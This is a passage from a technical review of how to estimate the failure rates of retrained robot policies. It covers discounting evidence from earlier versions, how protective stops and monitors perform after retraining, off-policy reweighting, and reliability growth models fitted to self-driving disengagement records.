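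With n = 0, the formula gives 95%. With n = 1,000, it gives

0.95 × 0.990 / (0.95 × 0.990 + 0.05 × 0.368) ≈ 98.1%.

An assessor who ignored A and started from 90% confidence in B would reach 96.0% with the same 1,000 trials. Reaching 99% takes 1,667 trials of B with A's record and 2,421 without it. In this example, A's record can replace at most about 755 trials of B, the number needed to raise confidence from 90% to 95%, however long the record is.

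Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that if a regulator required only 95% confidence, a φ of 95% would in theory make trials of B unnecessary. Some trials are still worthwhile when the change is an added stop, if only to check that it was wired correctly.

### Why retraining rarely qualifies

Fine-tuning a policy to remove a known failure resembles fixing a bug, and Salako and colleagues include bug fixes among the changes that can justify the premise. In their example, the new system is identical to the old one except for the repaired defects. Fine-tuning can change what the robot does in every task, so

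p_B = p_A − probability of fixed failures + probability of new failures.

The last term can be large: the simulated humanoid described earlier gained almost as many new failures as it lost old ones.

The balance between these terms also depends on how often A failed. Suppose fine-tuning removes half of A's failures and adds new ones with a total probability of 1 in 100,000. B then fails about half as often as A if A failed once in 1,000 tasks, but more than ten times as often if A failed once in a million. An assessor who thinks an update might work like this can't use the same φ for every possible p_A.

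Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work any changes made to improve performance, because better performance doesn't imply better safety. This excludes most retraining of robot policies, since developers retrain mostly to add a task or raise the success rate. Their main example of a qualifying change is a redesign that corrects a safety weakness, supported by an analysis of how faults in the system combine to cause an accident. No comparable analysis exists for retraining, which changes millions of weights.

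If a release adds a protective stop and also retrains the policy, the developer can treat these as separate changes. If the stop can only remove failures, the old trials still count as evidence for the old policy with the new stop. The developer then needs a separate argument for the retraining.

### Keeping safeguards out of retraining

A developer can also retrain the policy without changing the safeguards around it, so that earlier evidence about the safeguards remains valid. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual parts of a safety filter: a monitor that measures risk, a fallback policy, and a rule for when the fallback takes over. Retraining must not change any of these parts or the information they receive.

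Some filters don't meet this condition. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the policy's own attention, an internal signal of which parts of the image matter, to identify the object the robot is about to handle. It then treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If fine-tuning shifts that attention, the filter could exempt the wrong object, even though nobody has edited the filter.

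In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that also relies on the policy's internal signals, using recorded runs of four policies on real robot arms. On the task used to train the monitor, it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one about 62% of the time. On another task, with the policy fine-tuned for that task, this fell to 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Because the task and the weights changed together, the drop can't be attributed to the weights alone, and one of the four policies showed no drop. Retraining the monitor's last layer after every run raised the figure to 66%, but this changes the safeguard as well as the policy. The monitor also learned from ordinary task failures, which are far more common than harmful ones.

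A mathematical safety certificate can also depend on the policy. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies certificates based on a function of the robot's state whose expected value must not rise while the policy is in control. New weights change how the robot moves, so they can invalidate the certificate even if the function stays the same.

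Evidence such as the force-limiter and emergency-stop checks described earlier is the most likely to remain valid after retraining, because it concerns limits that hold for any command. But the share of dangerous situations that an emergency stop catches depends on which situations the policy creates.

### When the safeguard meets different hazards

Suppose a policy creates a hazard, such as moving towards a person's hand, in 1 task in 1,000, and a protective stop misses 1% of hazards. The failure probability is then

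0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

Confirming that figure directly takes 300,000 failure-free tasks. Estimating the two factors separately appears to take far fewer trials, since 10,000 tasks would produce about ten hazards, and 300 staged hazards without a miss would support a miss rate of 1%. After retraining, a developer might measure only the new hazard rate and keep the old miss rate.

Either factor can change. If the new version creates hazards three times as often and the miss rate stays at 1%, the failure probability triples. The miss rate can also rise without any change to the stop. Suppose the stop misses 0.5% of slow approaches to a person but 50% of fast ones, and retraining makes slow approaches rarer and fast ones more common:

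| Per million tasks | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Slow approaches | 990 | 99 |
| Fast approaches | 10 | 30 |
| All hazards | 1,000 | 129 |
| Share of hazards missed | 1% | 12% |
| Harmful failures | 10 | 15.5 |

The new version creates 87% fewer hazards but causes about 55% more harm. A developer who reused the old miss rate would predict 1.3 failures per million tasks, about a twelfth of the true figure.

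In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call the separate-factors argument "illusory" and produce this effect in a driving simulator. They saved five checkpoints while training a car's controller. A separate monitor with no learned parts detected obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking. They ran each checkpoint on 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the runs and allowed the monitor to brake in the last two seconds before each crash.

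In traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles, the fifth checkpoint crashed 0.51 times per kilometre without the monitor, compared with 0.69 for the second. But the monitor prevented only 60% of the fifth checkpoint's crashes, compared with 75% of the second's. With the monitor on, the fifth checkpoint therefore crashed 18% more often than the second. Averaged over all traffic conditions, using the second checkpoint's figure would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate by 39%.

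These cars were far worse than any a company would put on the road, and Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can happen. They don't estimate how often it does. They also left out crashes caused by the monitor, such as when a car brakes for no reason and another car hits it.

Bolla's results suggest that robot arms could have the same problem. On one set of simulated tasks, the policy π0.5 was unsafe in 59 of 200 runs without the filter, and the filter fixed 50 of them. Another policy, π0-FAST, was unsafe in 298 of 500 runs, and the same filter fixed only 122. Applying the filter's miss rate on π0.5 to π0-FAST would give about 9% unsafe runs with the filter, but the true figure was 37%. However, the two policies are different models and didn't run from exactly the same set of starting positions. The filter also depends partly on the policy to propose a safe alternative,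 while a simple protective stop doesn't.

An experiment on a real robot arm is more encouraging. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on different sets of demonstrations and placed an obstacle in the arm's path. Without a filter, 0%, 65% or 80% of runs were free of collisions, depending on the demonstrations. A filter that located the obstacle with its own vision model and adjusted the arm's movement prevented every collision in 20 runs of each policy.

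But 20 runs test the filter less thoroughly when the policy is safer. Without the filter, the safest of these policies would have collided in only about four of its 20 runs, and stopping all four collisions is consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%. The filter also modelled only the end of the arm, so a retrained policy that swung its elbow towards someone would create a hazard the filter wasn't built to prevent.

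People may also respond differently to a new version. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car that keeps a safety margin around a pedestrian's predicted path. Recordings made under one driving policy show how wide the margin must be, but a pedestrian may walk differently in front of a car that accelerates harder. Their solution is to widen the margin after an update:

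new margin = measured margin + β × change in the car's controls.

Here β is an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to the change. The guarantee is valid if β is large enough, but a robot maker would struggle to justify a value for warehouse workers or children in a kitchen.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the policy and its monitor together after every policy change. A developer can reduce that work by measuring the miss rate for each kind of hazard and using the highest, which covers any mix of those hazards. In the example above, 100,000 tasks with the new version would produce about 13 hazards, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 207 hazards per million tasks. If the stop can miss half of the fast approaches, the failure probability could still be about 1 in 10,000. The developer could have shown the same limit directly with 30,000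 failure-free tasks.

If the developer first improves the stop and shows that it misses at most 2% of any kind of hazard, the same 100,000 tasks support a bound of about 4 in a million. This bound has at least 90% confidence if each of the two bounds used to calculate it has 95%. Showing the 2% miss rate takes about 150 staged hazards of each kind without a miss. Those results remain useful after the next retraining, as long as the new version creates no kind of hazard that the developer left out of the staged tests.

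## Weighting old trials by similarity between versions

Retraining can add failures as well as remove them, so an assessor often can't justify high confidence that the new version is no worse. The old trials may still be useful evidence, because the two versions usually share an architecture, most of their training data and much of their behaviour. An assessor can give the old trials partial weight, either by choosing the weight directly, estimating it from the differences between earlier versions, or deriving it from how differently the old and new versions act.

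### Choosing a fixed discount

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they start a clinical trial and already have results from an older one with slightly different patients. One standard tool is the power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced in 2000. It takes the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those results for each possible value of p, and raises it to a power a between 0 and 1. For n_A failure-free trials of version A, this gives

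[(1 − p)^n_A]^a = (1 − p)^(a × n_A).

If version A passes 10,000 trials without a failure, and each trial has a weight of 0.2, they count as 2,000 trials of version B. Suppose the assessor starts with a uniform prior, and B then passes 1,000 trials of its own. The assessor can be 95% sure that B's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. Without A's trials, that bound would be 1 in 333.

For yes-or-no outcomes, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* multiplies both the number of failures and the number of trials by the weight, so a weight of 0.2 would turn five failures in 10,000 old trials into one in 2,000. If there are several old versions, each can have its own weight, which the software package *hdbayes* (2025) supports. A developer might give last month's version a weight of 0.5 and last year's a weight of 0.1.

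*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* says the main criticism of the method is that the weight is hard to choose. In a safety claim, a badly chosen weight can be dangerous because it can let an unsafe policy pass. Suppose A has passed 145,000 trials, which count as 29,000 at a weight of 0.2. B then needs only 1,000 failure-free trials to reach the 30,000 required for a claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 tasks. If B's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the claimed limit, it has a 37% chance of passing.

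More generally, let r be the share of the required trials that comes from A. If B's failure probability is just above the limit, its chance of being wrongly approved is

0.05^(1 − r).

This is 5% when all the trials come from B, 22% when half do, and 90% in the example, where one in thirty does. The original 5% guarantee holds again only if someone can justify the weight.

FDA's *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2010) deals with this partly by asking manufacturers to calculate such error rates in advance. It also recommends a minimum amount of data from the current trial, and says the agency may ask manufacturers to discount the earlier data if it would dominate. A robot developer could likewise borrow no more trials than B has itself passed, which would keep the chance of a wrong approval in this calculation to 22%.

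A formula for the best weight exists, but it answers a different question. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, asks which weight gives the best average predictions of the new data. For a single unknown probability, the answer is

a = 1 / (1 + 2 × n_A × D),

where D measures how easily one trial could tell the two versions apart:

D = p_A ln(p_A/p_B) + (1 − p_A) ln((1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B)).

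The number of borrowed trials, a × n_A, approaches a ceiling of 1/(2D) as the old record grows. In one of Reznik's examples, an event has a probability of 30% in the old data and 50% in the new, so 1,000 old observations are worth only about six new ones.

The same formula gives old trials much more weight when failures are rare. If A fails once in 100,000 tasks and B once in 10,000, D is about 0.000067, and 30,000 old trials get a weight of 0.2. The assessor would borrow the equivalent of about 6,000 trials from a version ten times safer than the one they are judging. This barely worsens average prediction, because both versions almost always succeed, but a safety claim depends on the difference in their failure rates. Reznik's numerical checks also used probabilities between 20% and 50%, and the approximation behind the formula is doubtful when the old data contain few or no failures.

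### Letting the results set the discount

Some methods give the old data less weight when they disagree with the new data. FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls this dynamic discounting and describes several forms. It defines a prior-data conflict as new results that are notably inconsistent with the prior, and recommends simulating such conflicts before the trial starts.

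In 2022 the agency approved Rebyota, a treatment that prevents a gut infection from returning, after a trial whose main analysis borrowed data from an earlier trial of the same product. But the infection returns often enough for a disagreement between trials to show up in the data, while harmful robot failures are so rare that two versions can have very different failure rates and both finish testing without one.

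Suppose again that A fails once in 100,000 tasks and B once in 10,000. In 1,000 trials, A has a 99% chance of no failures and B a 90% chance. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) describes a method that sets the weight according to how well the two data sets agree. If neither record contains a failure, the observed rates are identical and give the method no basis for reducing the weight.

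Another approach treats the weight as unknown and updates it along with the failure probability. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) applied this to two drug trials in which the outcome of interest occurred in 71.5% and 70.9% of patients. Although these rates were close, the data hardly changed their beliefs about the weight. They prove that if all weights from 0 to 1 are equally likely at the start, even unlimited matching data raise the average weight only from 0.5 to 0.6.

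The same calculation gives an equally weak result for a robot. With 30,000 failure-free trials of A and 1,000 of B, the average weight rises from 0.50 to 0.53. If B fails once in its 1,000 trials, the weight falls to about 0.33, which still lets the assessor borrow nearly 10,000 trials. *ANPP* (2024) cites a result that the weight goes to zero as data accumulate if the two sources truly differ, so more data would eventually correct this. But a developer who could collect that much data on B wouldn't need A's trials.

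Mixture priors can respond in the opposite way. An assessor might give a 50% weight to a prior based on A's 30,000 failure-free trials and 50% to a uniform prior, intending the second to take over if B behaves differently. Bayes' theorem then adjusts these weights after B's 1,000 trials:

| Failures of B in 1,000 trials | Final weight of the prior based on A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 97% |
| 2 | 50% |
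| 3 | 3% |

A failure-free result makes the assessor rely almost completely on A, although a version that fails once in 1,000 tasks on average would produce that result 37% of the time. The uniform prior protects poorly against this because it gives most of its probability to policies that fail in a large share of tasks. Almost any clean record rules those policies out, so the prior based on A gets most of the weight simply because the alternative fits the record badly.

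The assessor can improve the mixture by replacing the uniform prior with a specific concern, such as B failing once in 1,000 tasks. A single failure then cuts the weight of A's record to 8%, while no failures raise it to only 72%. If the concern is that B fails once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 clean trials raise the weight from 50% to just 52%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the weight the assessor chose at the start. Worst-case inference also depends on prior confidence, but it requires the assessor to state that confidence explicitly.

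### Treating versions as draws from one training process

Reznik suggests estimating the difference between old and new data from the spread among several earlier studies. For robot policies, the equivalent is the spread among earlier versions. A hierarchical model formalises this by giving each version its own failure probability, drawn from a distribution that the training process determines. The trials of each version are evidence about its own failure probability, and together they are evidence about the distribution.

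Suppose the process produces only good versions, which fail once in a million tasks, and bad ones, which fail once in 1,000. The assessor doesn't know what share are bad and starts by treating every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The developer has run 30,000 trials on earlier versions without a failure. How much this says about the next version depends on how many versions those trials covered:

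| Earlier versions tested | Trials of each | Chance that the next version is bad | Trials of the next version that this replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 33% | 690 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 20% | 1,390 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 9% | 2,340 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 5% | 2,960 |

The last column compares the assessor with one who has no old trials and so starts with a 50% chance that the next version is bad. Ten times as many trials of a single old version would leave the first row unchanged, because after 30,000 clean trials the assessor is already practically certain that this version was good. More trials of it would give no information about how often the process produces bad versions. If k versions have all proved good, the chance that the next one is bad is 1/(k + 2), however many trials each one passed.

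Pawel and colleagues make the same point about clinical trials. Each data set is one "unit of information" about how much studies differ, so two data sets can't give a precise estimate of that difference, however large they are. A developer with one old version and one new version has only two data sets.

Littlewood and colleagues raise two objections to similar two-stage models proposed for safety-critical equipment in the nuclear industry. The first is that an assessor must supply a prior for the unknown features of the process, which is even harder than supplying one for a single system. In the table's first row, an assessor who began by expecting one bad version in ten could have ended with 9% instead of 33%. That assessor and the one who ended with 33% would agree only after a long series of versions.

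The other objection is that the old systems must be similar enough to the new one for their record to apply, which is hard to demonstrate for software. A developer who changes the training data, the camera and the learning rate between releases isn't repeating the same process. The models also assume that, once the process is known, each system's failure rate is independent of the others. Fine-tuning each version from the previous one's weights breaks this assumption. A flaw in the first version can persist in all the rest, so ten such versions may provide little more evidence about the process than one.

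The FDA's device guidance gives a practical test of whether earlier studies are similar enough to a new one. Clinicians shouldn't be able to predict whether the new result will be higher or lower than the old ones, and engineers should be satisfied that design differences won't significantly alter performance. The guidance is fairly favorable to using data from earlier generations of a device, because most devices act physically and locally, which sometimes makes the effects of a minor modification predictable. Developers can't assume the effects of fine-tuning a policy are predictable in this way. Retraining to add a task or repair a fault also usually fails the test, because the developer expects a change in a particular direction.

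Retraining with only a new random seed fits the model much better, because nobody can say in advance which seed will be safer. The difference between seeds can be large, as it was for Cowling's SmolVLA models. A developer could train ten seeds with the same recipe and test each one to measure how much the results vary, but this wouldn't show what happens when the recipe changes.

Hierarchical models can also pool data across machines, as FDA suggests for trials at several hospitals. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) describes a related method for vehicles. It pools accident data from a whole fleet to estimate the accident probability in each driving condition. Each vehicle then combines these estimates with its own record of how often it meets each condition. Applied to the earlier warehouse example, this method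 would give a robot that makes half its trips through crowded aisles a failure probability of about 5 in 10,000, more than four times that of a robot that makes a tenth of its trips there.

Popov suggests that the method could also work for robots, but demonstrates it only on invented data, because the public accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail. The method corrects for differences in where the machines operate. To use it after retraining, an assessor would still need a way to relate the new version's failure probability in each condition to the old version's.

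### Bounds from differences in actions

An assessor can measure how differently two versions act instead of guessing how similar they are. If B chose the same actions as A with the same probabilities, it would fail just as often. This reasoning can extend mathematically to versions that are nearly the same, but the result is rarely useful.

The simplest measure is the total-variation distance between the two versions' action probabilities. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions. If version A brakes with probability 0.700 and version B with probability 0.701, and both otherwise continue, the distance is 0.001. We can then sample an action from each version jointly, so that the two actions differ only 0.1% of the time.

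Now imagine running both versions from the same start with linked sampling and the same chance events in the world. As long as they have chosen the same actions, they face the same scene. If the distance is never more than ε, each step adds at most ε to the chance that they have separated. Over H steps the total is at most Hε. B can fail where A succeeds only if they separate, so

p_B ≤ p_A + Hε.

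With 500 steps and a distance of 0.001, the bound adds 0.5 to the failure probability. A more exact calculation gives 1 − 0.999^500, or about 0.39, which is no more useful. For the bound to add at most 1 in 10,000, the distance could be no more than 2 in 10 million.

That is a very strict requirement for a robot arm. Suppose that A's movements at each step are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and that retraining shifts their average. The distance stays below 2 in 10 million only if the shift is less than about half a nanometre. For a policy that always picks the same action in the same situation, any shift gives the maximum distance of 1.

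The bound's ε can be the average distance over the situations that A encounters, so a developer could estimate it from A's logs without running B. But the bound counts every difference as a potential accident, because total-variation distance doesn't measure how far apart the actions are or what effects they have.

A bound on ratios works much better for rare failures. Suppose that, in every situation, B is at most 1 + δ times as likely as A to take any given action. The probability of a complete run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how the world responds. The world responds in the same way to both versions, so those terms cancel when one compares them. Any particular run is therefore at most (1 + δ)^H times as likely under B as under A. Adding up all the runs that end in harm gives

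p_B ≤ (1 + δ)^H × p_A.

With 500 steps and a limit of 1.001, the factor is 1.65. If A fails at most once in 10,000 tasks, B fails at most 1.65 times in 10,000. The factor also provides a justified weight for old trials, which the power prior lacks. Each failure-free trial of A counts as 1/1.65, or 0.61, of a trial of B, so 30,000 old trials count as about 18,200. But the factor grows quickly with the limit. At a limit of 1.01, it is about 145, and the same 30,000 trials count as only about 200.

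For most robot policies, nobody can show that such a limit holds. It must cover every action in every situation that A could reach, including ones that no test has produced. If both versions' movements are normally distributed with the same spread but slightly different averages, the ratio grows without limit as movements become more unusual, and those movements may be the ones that cause harm. Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and similar policies also don't provide a simple formula for the probability of an action.

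Some policies choose from a fixed list of actions and do provide the probability of each. A developer could then enforce the limit by running both versions together and capping each of B's probabilities at 1.001 times A's. The guarantee would hold, but the capped policy would choose differently from A in at most about one step in 1,000, or once every two tasks. This might allow a small correction to a policy that already works, but B could hardly learn a new task. For most updates, a limit strict enough to carry over the old evidence would also prevent the improvement the developer wanted.

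### Reweighting logged trials

A developer who can calculate the action probabilities doesn't need a worst-case limit to use them. Off-policy evaluation estimates how one policy would perform from runs of another. Kim and colleagues mention two families of methods, one based on learned predictions of future reward and one on reweighting the logged runs. Reweighting gives each run of A the weight

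w = product over all steps of (B's probability of the action taken) / (A's probability of the action taken).

A run counts double if B would be twice as likely to produce it as the version that was tested. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs. Uesato and colleagues use the same calculation, but their weights correct for differences in starting scenes rather than in actions.

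If none of A's runs failed, the estimate of B's failure probability is zero, whatever the weights are. It is zero whether B fails once in a hundred tasks or once in a million. Learned predictions have the same problem, since a model trained on runs without harm has no examples of harm. So off-policy evaluation can't extract a failure probability from a record without failures, which is the kind a developer most wants to reuse.

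The estimate for the new policy, B, is still unreliable when the old policy, A, failed only a few times. Suppose A failed in 3 of 30,000 runs, and those three runs have weights of 0.01, 0.2 and 40. The estimated failure rate for B is 40.21/30,000, or about 1.3 in 1,000. Without the third failure, it would be about 7 in a million. A single run changes the estimate by a factor of almost 200, and the developer can't tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

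Large differences between weights are normal in long tasks because each weight is a product of hundreds of ratios. A common way to estimate the effective size of a weighted sample is to divide the number of runs by the average squared weight. Suppose the policy controls one joint, its movements are normally distributed, and retraining shifts their mean by a tenth of a standard deviation at every step. Over 500 steps, the average squared weight is e^(500 × 0.1²), or about 148, so 30,000 runs have an effective sample size of about 200. If six joints all shift by this much, the average squared weight is e^30, or about 10 trillion, and the effective sample size is practically zero.

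The logs can also lack the relevant actions. If B sometimes swings its elbow towards a person and A never did, the logs don't show what happens next, and reweighting them can't supply that information. The estimate will then be too low, and the error can't be detected from the logs.

Reweighting is more practical for short stretches of a task and for events more common than harm. A developer could take 1,000 logged moments when a person came close to the arm and reweight only the next ten steps. With the same shift in all six joints, the average squared weight is about 1.8, so these moments are about as informative as 550 with B controlling the arm. That might be enough to show that B is much more likely than A to move within 5 cm of the person, in which case the developer could reject B before anyone stands near it. This requires A's logs to contain the observations, the actions and their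 probabilities, which a developer should start recording before the next retraining. Even after a good result, the developer would have to run B to find out how often it gets into such situations.

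## Estimating failure rates across a series of versions

A developer who has released many versions can look at their failures in sequence, which may show whether the robot is becoming safer and how quickly. Software engineers do this with reliability growth models, which are statistical models of how failures become rarer as people test and correct a system.

### Models of finding and fixing faults

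These models are based on a simple picture of ordinary software. A program contains some number of faults, and each one causes a failure when the program receives an input that triggers it. A programmer then finds and removes the fault, and testing continues until the next failure. Each repair leaves fewer faults, so the intervals between failures should get longer.

The Jelinski–Moranda model assumes that the program starts with N faults and that each causes failures at the same rate, b. Before the i-th failure, the program's failure rate is

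b × (N − i + 1).

*Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) explains that the model also assumes programmers remove each fault as soon as it appears. Every repair therefore lowers the rate by the same amount, and the rate reaches zero after N repairs.

The Goel–Okumoto model describes the expected number of failures by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here a is the expected number of failures if testing went on forever, and the failure rate at time t is abe^(−bt). The chance of getting through a further period x without a failure is e^(−[m(t + x) − m(t)]). *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses the model to decide when to stop testing.

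In real programs, a few faults tend to cause most of the failures. Testing finds those faults early, so later repairs help less. The Musa–Okumoto model allows for this with

m(t) = (1/c) ln(1 + r₀ct),

where r₀ is the initial failure rate and c controls how quickly it falls. The rate at time t is r₀/(1 + r₀ct). It keeps falling but never reaches zero.

### Fitting the models to a failure log

Suppose a warehouse robot drops a load eight times in 5,000 test tasks, and the developer corrects the cause after each drop. The gaps between drops are 300, 250, 400, 450, 700, 600, 1,000 and 1,300 tasks.

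Fitting the Jelinski–Moranda model means finding the N and b that make these gaps most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* (1985) applies it to a model of this kind. For any given N, the best value of b is

b = 8 / Σ (N − i + 1)tᵢ,

where tᵢ is the i-th gap. If N is 9, the sum is 21,700 and b is 3.7 in 10,000. The developer repeats this for other values of N and compares how probable each makes the log:

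| Faults at the start | Faults left | Current failure rate | Probability of the log, relative to the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.7 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 4 | 8.7 in 10,000 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 12 | 12.5 in 10,000 | 0.57 |
| No improvement at all | – | 16 in 10,000 | 0.35 |

In the best fit, one fault remains and would cause a drop about once in 2,700 tasks. But the log is nearly as probable if the robot will never drop a load again, or if four faults remain and it fails more than twice as often as in the best fit. Eight failures are also too few to rule out that the repairs had no effect.

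The choice of model also matters. Goel–Okumoto gives a current rate of about 9 in 10,000 and Musa–Okumoto about 10 in 10,000 when fitted to the same log. Jelinski–Moranda forecasts about one more drop over the next 5,000 tasks, Goel–Okumoto three and Musa–Okumoto four.

### Forecasting takeovers of self-driving cars

The largest public records for testing such models on a learned system come from California. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every disengagement, meaning that the car leaves autonomous mode and a human driver takes over.

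Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, studied 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months while it kept updating its software. They applied eight reliability growth models. Past work had shown that no single model is accurate everywhere and that the plausibility of a model's assumptions is a poor guide to its accuracy, so they scored each model on the accuracy of its forecasts. Waymo had published only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's mileage, and repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results.

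After each disengagement, every model predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one. Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the predictions were systematically too high or too low. For example, if 70% of the actual distances are shorter than a model's predicted median, the model is too optimistic. Most models were biased. Goel–Okumoto was among the optimistic ones, and Musa–Okumoto had the least bias.

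They next recalibrated the models, using each model's past errors to correct its next prediction. If a model had been optimistic, for example, its predicted distances became shorter. Recalibration removed most of the bias and brought the models' predictions closer together. They measured accuracy by how much probability each model had given to the distance that then occurred. After about the 400th disengagement, four of the recalibrated models did equally well and Goel–Okumoto did worse. Those four predicted a median distance of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

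Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, compared four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They fitted three standard curves (Musa–Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a spline, a flexible curve that can follow almost any pattern as long as the cumulative count never falls. They judged the results with a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The spline scored clearly better than the standard curves for Waymo and Pony AI and slightly better for Cruise. For Zoox, the best model was Musa–Okumoto with no improvement, which is a constant rate. Among the standard curves, Gompertz suited Waymo and Cruise best and Weibull suited Pony AI best, so a developer couldn't have relied on another company's choice of model.

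Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed the same events with a simpler model, in which each company's rate per mile changes by a constant percentage every month. The table sets the two analyses side by side, with 95% intervals calculated from the errors that Pan and colleagues report:

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Rate per 1,000 miles | Rate at start and end, from the best standard curve | Monthly change, from the simpler model |
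|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | About 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% (−5% to +1%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | 0.2 to about 0.05 | −7% (−9% to −5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | 10 to about 0.1 | −14% (−20% to −6%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | About 0.6 throughout | +1% (−4% to +5%) |

Waymo's improvement looks substantial in the first analysis but could be chance in the second. A standard Poisson model assumes that monthly counts vary only as much as independent random events would, but Waymo's varied about twice as much. Pan and colleagues widened their margins of error to match, and concluded that the honest course was to keep monitoring Waymo instead of reporting progress. A change of routes or cars could cause such extra variation, and in a robot fleet, so could one busy week or one dirty camera.

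Pony AI's starting rate of 10 events per 1,000 miles should also be treated with caution, because every event in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

Raw counts would also have been misleading, since Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring time by use, such as miles driven or the number of times an algorithm runs. A robot's use is most naturally measured in tasks.

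### Why a disengagement is not a crash

A disengagement can mean that the technology failed, or only that the driver felt uneasy. A cautious driver disengages more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Disengagement counts also leave out dangerous moments when nobody took over, which are the ones most likely to end in a crash.

Harm can even increase while disengagements fall. Zhao and colleagues warn that drivers may become worse at stepping in as the car improves, because they trust it more and pay less attention. The same could happen to someone supervising a robot arm. Suppose the old version creates 101 dangerous moments in 100,000 tasks, and the operator intervenes in time in 100 of them. Over the same number of tasks, the new version creates only 50, but the operator has grown used to it working and intervenes in time in only 45. Interventions have fallen by 55%, but harmful failures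 have risen from one to five.

A company that measures safety by disengagements also gives its staff a reason to reduce disengagements instead of crashes. In their longer 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues conclude that extrapolating the trend helps with planning tests but isn't a suitable basis for a safety claim.

### What retraining does to the assumptions

The idea of fixing individual faults fits learned policies poorly, because fine-tuning after a robot drops a load doesn't correct a single faulty line of code and can change what the robot does in other tasks.

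One failure in a learned system can also cause others. Pan and colleagues describe a driving simulation in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. Errors in one module could trigger errors in the others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results worse.

All three growth models described above also assume that a repair never makes things worse. Retraining easily can, for instance when a policy forgets an earlier task. Suppose the eighth repair in the warehouse log was a round of fine-tuning that raised the failure rate to 50 in 10,000. The log up to that point is the same as before, so the Jelinski–Moranda estimate is still 3.7 in 10,000. If the next drop comes after only 200 tasks, refitting the model raises the estimate to just 8.4 in 10,000, about a sixth of the true rate, because the model attributes the short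 gap mostly to chance.

This is why Zhao and colleagues say that a growth model can't support a safety decision even if its past forecasts were accurate. The decision depends on the forecast for the policy after its latest change. If that change broke the trend, the data won't show it until something fails.

The operational profile can shift as well, since a robot that does well usually gets new work. Suppose fine-tuning halves the failure rate on a robot's original tasks, from 10 to 5 in 10,000. Its owner then gives it harder tasks, which make up 20% of its work and on which it fails 40 times in 10,000. The overall rate is

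0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12 in 10,000.

A robot's overall failure rate can rise when its owner adds harder tasks, even if the robot has improved at every task it did before. Removing the harder tasks would then lower the rate without any change to the policy. Estimating a separate trend for each kind of task avoids this confusion, but each estimate is then based on fewer failures.

Growth models are still useful for planning. The forecasts of one to four more drops in 5,000 tasks are too vague for a safety claim, but a manager can use them to estimate how much repair work to expect. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a well-calibrated forecast could help an assessor choose a prior for the current version and then update it with trials of that version.

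Checking for a trend doesn't require a growth model. If the warehouse robot had never improved, the first seven drops would have come at around task 2,500 on average, halfway to the eighth. They actually came at around task 1,670 on average, and a robot that never improved would produce an average that early about 6% of the time. For learned systems, Pan and colleagues recommend treating each retraining as a repair, recording which version was running at each failure, and comparing the failure rates before and after retraining. This approach allows the rate to jump up or down, but each version needs enough failures of its own for the comparison to be informative.

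### A worst-case bound from the number of faults

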